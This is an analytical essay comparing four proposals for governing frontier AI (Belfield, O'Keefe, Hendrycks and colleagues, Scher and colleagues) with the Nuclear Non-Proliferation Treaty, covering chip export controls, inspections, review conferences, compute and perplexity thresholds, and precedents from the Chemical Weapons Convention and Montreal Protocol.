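Several proposals for governing frontier AI would give states an incentive to accept inspections, similar to the one under the NPT. A state that keeps nuclear inspectors out, as Iran is doing, risks losing access to nuclear trade. Under these proposals, a state that refused AI inspections would risk losing access to advanced chips. The proposals follow the rest of the NPT less closely. Three of the four main proposals would put duties on the leading states, but none takes those duties from Article VI, and only one provides for regular reviews open to all parties. No AI arrangement in force in December 2026 combines such reviews with binding duties on those that have frontier capabilities.

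The four proposals draw on the treaty to different degrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the treaty's Article III. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes "loose inspiration" from the NPT and the IAEA. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word "nonproliferation" for a policy that needs no treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement and lists historical precedents for each article, including several from the NPT. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until doing so is safe.

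### Chips in place of uranium

All four proposals would control who can get advanced chips, and Belfield explains most fully how this could work. An International AI Agency would set standards for training frontier models safely and securely, and monitor whether states and companies followed them. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

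To comply, a government would have to regulate its own AI companies. It might require a risk assessment before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute). It might also audit large data centres and have independent experts test new models before release.

Under Belfield's proposed agreement, a country that failed inspection would lose its supply of the best chips until it complied. This is stricter than Article III(2) of the treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards but not on the receiving country's general conduct.

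Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Chips are also hard to stockpile, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A country that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep buying, so the suppliers could keep making demands.

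The agreement would develop in stages:

- Chip companies would give each advanced chip a unique ID and report transfers to a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies.
- Auditors would make random checks, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any chip that went missing.
- Manufacturers would add security features. For example, a chip could answer a coded signal, and the delay would show whether it was roughly where its owner claimed.
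- Members would withhold chips from countries outside the inspection system.

O'Keefe would extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights (the trained parameters) of high-risk models. He compares the first version of his scheme to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western supplier countries coordinated their export controls. The countries subject to those controls were not members.

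Hendrycks and colleagues have the narrower aim of keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors" such as terrorists. They want governments to track advanced chips, license their export and protect model weights from theft. Each government would enforce these controls itself, without an international inspectorate.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most exact rules. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The limit on chips makes the limits on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone trying to pass the higher limit secretly would have to wait that long or assemble a larger cluster that inspectors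 might find.

None of these proposals has a cut-off date like the NPT's 1 January 1967. Under Belfield's agreement, any country that passed the AI agency's inspections could buy chips and train frontier models with them, which is fairer on paper than the NPT's closed class of nuclear-weapon states. But only a few chip producers need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could set the terms, and everyone else would have to accept them or go without chips. Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

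American policy has so far changed too often to support such a system. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for chip purchases, but the Trump administration said in May that it was withdrawing the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. If buyers can get chips by offering money or waiting for a new administration, they have less reason to accept inspections.

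### What the other states would receive

One of the three main commitments O'Keefe proposes is the closest equivalent to Article IV, which covers sharing peaceful nuclear technology. States that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Help could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, or cash.

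O'Keefe acknowledges that many developing countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short. He wants recipients to help design the programme from the start. The NPT's non-nuclear states could only ask for changes to a draft written by the superpowers. But his plan, like Article IV, sets no amounts, so recipients would still have no way to show that a rich member had given too little.

Generous sharing can also weaken a supplier's control, because a country that received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Providing access to a model over the internet is safer for the supplier, which can end that access at any time, but that ability also makes the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

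Belfield bases the benefits in his plan on the IAEA's founding statute, which is older than the NPT. The IAEA has to promote nuclear energy as well as inspect it, and the AI agency would have the same dual mandate. It might help countries build skills and computing infrastructure, or organise joint projects for the public good. This promotional role is still a general aim. The most definite benefit in the plan is the right of compliant countries to buy chips.

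The main benefit for members under the draft by Scher and colleagues is also permission to use the technology. They could own large chip clusters under supervision and keep running existing AI models, while sales of AI chips to non-members would be denied by default. The agreement's technical body could also approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The states on the governing council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget, so other members would not have to pay for inspections.

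Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer other countries a comparable treaty right. If the controls they propose kept terrorists from using frontier AI, countries without it would still benefit, but those countries could not demand anything in return for cooperating.

### What the leading states would give up

Belfield and O'Keefe would both require states with frontier AI capabilities to regulate their own companies. An American company planning a large training run, for example, would have to meet internationally agreed standards. In this respect the United States would accept more than it does under the NPT, where it allows inspections only voluntarily.

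But neither proposal would make a leading state stop advancing. Belfield also explores a joint project, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars, in which the United States and its allies would build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models themselves. Its members would accept safety rules and probably increase their lead over everyone else. Article I of the NPT similarly leaves the five nuclear-weapon states free to improve their weapons.

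Enforcement would also be weaker against the leaders. O'Keefe proposes expelling members that break the rules and cutting them off from frontier hardware and software. That is a serious threat to a country that imports all its chips. The United States is somewhat exposed too, because it relies on Taiwan to manufacture advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Yet Belfield doubts that America's East Asian allies could defy it for long, since they depend on it for defence.

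O'Keefe also acknowledges that states may be lenient towards their own leading companies, and may find it even harder to regulate AI that their governments are developing. He thinks the plan would work best if private companies did most of the development and governments regulated them in good faith.

The proposals differ on whether China would join. Belfield thinks the AI agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of rivalry, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to chip controls. O'Keefe leaves open whether countries that are not democracies could join. If China stayed out, the agreement would bind only one of the two leading AI powers, and its members would try to slow the other by denying it chips. The NPT, by contrast, had the support of both superpowers from the start of drafting.

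Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain the leading states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, a strike on its data centres. No law would require restraint, and only states with good intelligence and the means of sabotage could apply the pressure. A country like Kenya would have to hope that the great powers' interests matched its own.

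The draft agreement would require far more of the leading states. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which Belfield would begin extra scrutiny. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already took about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement, and they write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

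These proposals use as precedents treaties in which leading powers limited themselves. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START I required deep cuts in deployed nuclear weapons. All three set numerical limits, which Article VI of the NPT does not. Anyone who wants to bind the leading states has good reason not to copy Article VI, so its absence from these proposals does not show an intent to leave those states unconstrained.

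### Who could question the leaders?

The draft agreement follows Article VIII of the NPT most closely in its provision for reviews. Three years after the agreement took effect, and every three years after that, the governing council would convene a conference, open to all parties, to examine how it was working. The drafters chose a shorter interval than the NPT's five years because AI changes quickly, and they suggest that even three may be too long.

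The conference would have little power. The United States and China could amend the agreement without anyone else's approval, while other parties could only recommend changes. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the parties that have ratified it.

The same two states would also control much of the enforcement. Every council member would have to consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site or a formal finding that a state had broken the agreement. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory.

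The United States and China would still have strong checks on each other. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, in any member country, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each government would also receive everything the technical body learned and conduct its own intelligence work. As a last resort, a member could, without asking the council first, take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. If the council then deadlocked, the leading states would be relying on much the same threat as in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

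The NPT gives its parties unequal duties, but any of them can block a review conference's final document. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the same limits on AI in every country while giving the United States and China much more power over the agreement than other parties. A company in Brazil would need American and Chinese permission for a medium-sized training run, but Brazil would have no inspector of its own in either country. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors, but a council of two states with vetoes is closer to the UN Security Council.

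An earlier version gave other countries much more influence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but also creates a conference of all parties, which meets at least once a year and gives each party one vote. The conference would set policy, control the budget, elect ten of the council's fifteen members and consider possible violations. A majority of the council could order an inspection anywhere, even in the United States or China. There would still be a review every three years, and any party could block an amendment.

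That version joins universal review to binding duties on capability-holders more fully than any of the other proposals. Oddly, its five permanent council seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council. Russia would therefore have a guaranteed seat, while the Netherlands and South Korea, which the chip controls depend on, would have to win election.

Scher and colleagues explain that a smaller group can change the agreement faster, and that their council reflects which countries matter most in AI. The first reason is weak, because even in the earlier version the agency's head could change a training limit immediately for thirty days, and a majority of the council could then make the change last. The second is stronger, because the United States and China would be much less likely to accept inspections that other countries could order.

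O'Keefe proposes a milder form of review. Experts from a central organisation would inspect or evaluate members, and members would also evaluate one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The United States would have to answer for its own regulation. O'Keefe also wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, but does not specify whether every member would take part in every evaluation. Belfield describes no review meeting at which all members could question the chip producers.

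### Does the pattern hold?

The table compares these proposals with the NPT. One might expect them to leave out the treaty's duty on leading states and its universal reviews, but to copy its limits on other states and its promised benefits.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who is inspected | What others receive | What the leading states give up | Can all members review them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
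| NPT | All parties, with different duties | Non-nuclear-weapon states; the five only by voluntary offer | Peaceful nuclear technology, in no set amount | The right to transfer weapons; they must also pursue disarmament talks | Yes, about every five years |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Members, including chip producers | Members' AI companies and large data centres | Access to chips; help with skills and computing | Freedom to train frontier models without common safeguards | No such meeting described |
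| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Members | Members, by experts and by one another | Model access, computing, training or cash | Freedom from common safety rules; some of the gains from AI | Partly, through peer evaluation |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No state, by treaty | Nobody, internationally | No treaty right | Nothing by treaty; they risk sabotage | No |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | All parties, with the same limits | All parties, though the US and China can veto some inspections | Supervised use of chips and existing models | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Every three years, without power to amend |
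| Earlier draft (*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*) | All parties, with the same limits | All parties, without a veto | Supervised use of chips and existing models | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP | At least once a year |

All four proposals limit access to chips, and most offer something in return. Three also give the leading states duties that are more specific than those in Article VI, although two of those three would let those states keep advancing their AI. Only the draft agreement, in both versions, provides for a regular review conference open to all.

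Four proposals are too few to establish a general rule, especially since all of them draw on nuclear policy in some way. The most likely reason for the missing reviews is that the proposals are mainly meant to persuade the leading states. Belfield and O'Keefe both write about what the United States and its allies could do with their control of the chip supply. A conference where 190 countries can criticise American companies does little to persuade the US government. Such a conference would matter more to the countries whose cooperation the agreement needed later.

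### What exists in December 2026

The existing arrangements keep these elements apart. In the United States, AI companies have made voluntary commitments about their own conduct. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

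These commitments cover several of the world's most important AI developers, and outside audits could reveal a lot. But the commitments are voluntary, the companies hire the auditors, and other governments have no role. The arrangement resembles the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA, but without an international inspector.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.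 Other countries therefore have no text to hold either government to, and no meeting where they can ask about the agreement.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every state, and an independent scientific panel of 40 experts. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel produces an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which governments without their own AI experts can use.

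But the dialogue has no agreement to review. The Assembly gave it no power to inspect anyone or impose duties, and limited both the dialogue and the panel to non-military AI. A small state can ask the United States or China about a dangerous model, but neither has to answer. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it has not fully accepted even this mild scrutiny.

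Binding rules exist in narrower settings. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, including American ones, but European authorities enforce it and other countries have no role. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, provides for a conference of its parties. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States has signed it. But the convention mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no special duties for states with frontier AI, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

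## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fail?

An AI agreement that places special duties on states with advanced AI would have to define which states qualify. The NPT's drafters could set a cutoff date because a nuclear test is a clear event, but AI becomes dangerous gradually. The comparison also fails for much of the control of materials, because anyone can copy software and algorithms keep improving. The two cases are more alike in why governments sign agreements and how they behave afterwards.

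A comparison that fails in places can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of them do not need the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others use nuclear history as a warning. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so the sample probably favours the comparison, but the argument does not depend on how many authors agree.

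### Scarce chips and spreading knowledge

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI developers need chips. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have.

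Belfield's figures on suppliers are evidence against this, since advanced chips depend on fewer manufacturers than nuclear goods do. Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the natural scarcity of nuclear materials. Many countries mine uranium, but the plants that enrich it are hard to build and run. The main bottleneck in both fields is therefore specialised equipment.

The two sides mostly disagree about how long the supply chain will stay concentrated. Belfield describes it as it is now, while Horowitz and Kahn think the concentration is temporary, partly because export controls encourage buyers to develop substitutes. Nuclear export controls probably only delayed most determined buyers too, and the delay was still valuable. But after a ten-year delay, an AI project will need far less compute to do the same thing, while a bomb programme will still need about as much plutonium.

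Two other differences favour the sceptics. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder to detect than nuclear material, and trained model weights have no nuclear equivalent. Hatz takes both points from work on compute governance by researchers who support controlling chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them indefinitely, and inspectors cannot recover the copies.

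The group of states with a given AI capability will grow. OpenAI expects risky capabilities to spread beyond "a few frontier laboratories" as open models approach today's frontier. Unequal duties that cover the most advanced systems at any time may continue to fall on a few states, because staying at the frontier is expensive. But if the duties cover a fixed dangerous capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, more states will have models with that capability every year, and special duties for leading states will gradually have to become general ones.

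### Companies with something to sell

Nuclear weapons have almost no commercial use, although Brazil and India once hoped that peaceful explosions would change that. States build them only deliberately, and few people grow rich from them. AI is useful in nearly every industry, and the private companies developing it expect enormous profits. A government that accepted strict limits on AI would have to overcome opposition from its own companies and their investors as well as its generals.

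One reply is that a ban would remove much of the profit from training an illegal model, because the company could hardly advertise it and customers would have to keep it secret too. This is a good argument for the most extreme limits, though lost profit would not deter a government that wanted such a model for military advantage. The argument is much weaker for ordinary safety rules, because a company could quietly skip some of the tests and still sell a legal product.

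Commercial developers are also easier to regulate in some ways than a secret weapons programme. They need chips, electricity, customers and hundreds of skilled employees, any of whom might report a violation. Under the NPT, states such as Japan have long been responsible for private companies that run reactors. In 1967, West German officials feared that the treaty would hold back their industry, and the drafters responded partly by promising to share civilian technology. Much more money is at stake in AI, so a similar promise would have to be far more specific to be persuasive.

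### Giving up something nobody has built

The five nuclear-weapon states already had their weapons when the treaty opened for signature, and they kept them. A sceptic can reasonably say that the great powers supported the NPT because it required them to give up little. An agreement against superintelligence would require the United States and China to forgo what their leaders may regard as the greatest military and economic advantage in history.

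Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, reach a similar conclusion from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable. No event has yet led to the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima created about nuclear weapons.

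The best reply is that each great power, even one that hoped to cheat, would still want every other state to comply. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would also not see a shared ban as much of a sacrifice. The great powers would therefore have a common interest, as they did in 1968, though this depends on leaders believing the warnings.

Under an agreement against superintelligence, the United States and China would be in much the same position as Sweden, West Germany and Japan were under the NPT. Those three countries gave up a weapon that they could have built but had not, so they are a closer precedent than the five nuclear-weapon states. They show that a technically advanced state will sometimes give up a capability before acquiring it. But West Germany and Japan had an American promise of protection, and nobody could offer the United States or China anything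 similar.

### When one violator is too many

The NPT is still useful even though four states now have nuclear weapons besides the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. But an agreement meant to prevent even one catastrophic AI system might fail after a single successful violation.

Strict limits can make cheating more rewarding. If two rivals have 1,500 warheads each and one secretly builds another 500, the balance hardly changes, but if both have none, 500 secret warheads could be decisive. Arms control negotiators have usually left each side with plenty of weapons, which makes small violations tolerable. A complete ban on superintelligence could not provide that margin, because a violator might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

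An imperfect agreement could still give researchers time to make advanced AI safer. Limits can also have a margin if they apply well before the dangerous point. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this by keeping undeclared clusters too small to reach the banned level of training quickly. The size of that margin depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

The objection applies much less to agreements with other aims. If members of O'Keefe's Chips for Peace agreed on safety tests and one failed to enforce them, the danger would increase, but the other members' tests would still prevent some accidents. Such an agreement can tolerate a few violators, as the NPT has.

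### Inspectors in the data centre

An inspector at a civilian reactor is unlikely to see many military secrets if the operator is following the rules, but a data centre might hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' files and an intelligence agency's work. If Chinese inspectors asked to check an American spy agency's servers for secret AI training, the United States would almost certainly refuse, and the inspectors could not verify any assurance it gave them instead.

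Negotiators have solved smaller versions of this problem. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors at an AI site might similarly confirm how many chips it has and whether it is running a large training job, without reading the data. Baker, who studied nuclear verification, thought verification for AI could become manageable if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Neutral inspectors could also reduce the fear of espionage.

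Those methods suit large commercial sites best. Military sites are much harder to check, and the NPT offers little help because its inspectors do not enter them in the nuclear-weapon states. Hatz also reviews a work which found that American cooperation with Russia and China on complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust, since each side risked revealing sensitive information. An AI agreement would need the same trust between governments that suspect each other of stealing AI technology.

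### Who counts as a capability-holder?

Horowitz and Kahn also argue in AI Frontiers that a state either has the bomb or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb transforms the state's position. AI instead becomes more valuable as it performs better, with no obvious point at which a state "has" it.

The ability to build a bomb also grows by degrees, though. Inspectors use the IAEA's estimate of how much plutonium one bomb needs, even though it is a disputed convention. A limit can be somewhat arbitrary and still work, as speed limits do. The more serious difference is that an AI limit would keep going out of date.

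Governments would also have a different reason to argue about the definition. The NPT made recognition as a nuclear-weapon state a privilege, and India resented being left out. If an AI agreement gave special duties to capability-holders, states would try to stay just below the threshold for counting as one.

The NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 worked because governments knew which states had tested nuclear weapons, although the test criterion missed Israel, which built weapons without openly testing them. An AI agreement could use the public release of a sufficiently capable model as its criterion, but developers can postpone a release while using the model internally. A fixed date would also exempt latecomers from the special duties, whereas in the nuclear treaty, states that missed the date came under the ban on acquiring weapons.

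A compute limit would cover new capability-holders automatically, and officials could apply it before training began by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the time they would run. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield proposes to begin extra scrutiny.

A training limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs already looks too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had used less compute than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds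 each year, lowering the limit tenfold would keep the rule up to date for only about two years.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous training might soon be possible outside monitored clusters. Another member replied that McCandlish had spoken only of most models, so Anthropic's largest may still have exceeded 10²⁶. If it did, monitoring compute would still help a regulator find the biggest projects, but a state could reach the frontier without one that large.

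Counting training compute also misses capabilities that come from other sources. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many planned AI laws assumed models would improve through larger training runs, just as companies were turning to systems that reason for longer when they answer. Measuring compute also doesn't determine which state is responsible. If an American company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates, both governments could claim or deny that the duties are theirs.

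An agreement could set its limit by measured capability, which comes closest to what its parties care about. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model a single score, but the scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If an agreement had set its limit at 155, nobody could have been sure which side the model was on. The pace of improvement is also uncertain. The best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, so models could reach a limit that looked safely distant much sooner than its drafters expected.

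Officials also cannot measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it may already be dangerous or vulnerable to theft. Developers normally want high test scores, but a legal limit on abilities would give them a reason to want low ones, and it is easier to make a capable model fail a test than to make a weak one pass.

### The perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. This OpenAI proposal is meant to measure capability earlier, while avoiding some of the weaknesses of compute as a measure.

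A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be eight, as though it were choosing at random among eight tokens.

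Pachocki suggested that laboratories commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen after a violation.

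The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it also accounts for better algorithms in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer that achieved the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute would still reach the limit. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made this point while speaking personally. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), collected the comments in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

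Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but objected that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive feedback. The figures in Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, show how much this matters:

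| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

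Kaplan also argued that developers could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never uses the letter Z could be very capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives every word containing Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to judge, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Auditors might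 have to read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its developer had hidden some of its ability.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think obvious gaming would be noticed and the rules improved. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended, or somebody stole those discoveries, progress could suddenly accelerate. But they think a temporary delay would usually be worth that risk.

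Kaplan's objection about gaming seems the less serious one, since auditors can make gaming harder. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is more damaging because nobody had to cheat. Kaplan would instead combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would place outside auditors inside the laboratories. That would give a better picture but require much more access than most governments would readily grant each other.

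For defining capability-holders, each measure is useful at a different stage:

| Measure | When officials could apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date | At signature | Exempts latecomers, and needs a clear event |
| Compute | Before training | Misses efficient developers |
| Perplexity | During or after pretraining | Misses later training; open to gaming |
| Capability score | After training | Comes late; developers can hide abilities |

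A compute limit is probably the best way to decide which states need inspecting, because officials can apply it early and check it against physical chips. Measured capabilities are better for deciding which states should have the heaviest duties. An agreement could use both, but it would have to revise the thresholds often, and the NPT's amendment rules would not work for that.

### What carries over

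In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn recommend abandoning the nuclear model and learning instead from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that nearly every country uses. This is sensible for most AI products, but it offers less guidance on unequal duties, because aviation does not give two or three countries a capability that might endanger everyone else.

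The nuclear lessons about institutions and incentives are more likely to apply to AI, since they depend little on uranium. Governments accepted inspections partly because they wanted their neighbours inspected too. They bargained harder before the treaty became permanent, and the nuclear-weapon states avoided setting themselves a deadline for disarmament. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could have the same motives even if the technology were entirely different. However, these lessons come from one treaty, and there is no way to test which of them were accidents of Cold War history.

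Lessons from the physical control of nuclear material need new evidence from AI before they can be applied to it. Nuclear inspectors have used roughly the same threshold quantities of plutonium and uranium for decades, whereas Anthropic changed its recommended compute threshold by a factor of ten in 2026 alone.

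## What would make the duties of leading AI states firmer than Article VI?

A duty is firmer than Article VI if other governments can tell whether a state has met it. That requires a specific action, a deadline and a means of checking, none of which Article VI has. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer have all three. Both put heavier burdens on some states than on others, and both have worked much better than Article VI. But precise terms can't make a leading AI state join an agreement, and may give it more reason to stay out.

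### Are unequal duties the problem?

Equal duties are not enough by themselves to make states comply with a treaty, which suggests that unequal duties are not the NPT's main fault. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons for every member but has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons anyway, until defectors exposed the programme.

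The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, also applies the same ban to every member, but only the eight states that declared stockpiles had anything to destroy. It required them to destroy at least 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of its entry into force, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. Members could extend the final deadline to fifteen years at most. The eight states also had to submit annual plans and reports, open their stores to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at 48 hours' notice, and pay for both the destruction and the inspections.

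Most of the states that possessed chemical weapons needed extra time to destroy them. The treaty's members moved the American and Russian deadlines to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) reports that by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 percent of about 28,000 tons, and Russia 60 percent of about 40,000. That December the members let both countries and Libya finish late, without formally finding them in breach. Iran objected that the American delay was "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". Iran had political reasons to complain, but anyone could check its claim against the treaty's deadline. No government can check compliance with Article VI this way, because Article VI sets no deadline.

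Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. By then, according to OPCW (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but hid some of its weapons instead of declaring them. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) describes eleven years of obstruction by the former government. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026) reports that they restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government had begun to cooperate. The next month, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq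 Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and it openly sets unequal deadlines. Industrial countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996, with a few exceptions, while developing countries that used little of them had until 2010. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by the industrial countries, which has provided more than four billion dollars to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that the protocol covers.

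| | NPT, Article VI | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Pursue negotiations | Destroy all stocks | Stop making and using listed chemicals |
| Deadline | None | Ten years, or fifteen at most | Fixed dates, later for developing countries |
| Who checks | Nobody | International inspectors | A committee of parties, using annual data reports |
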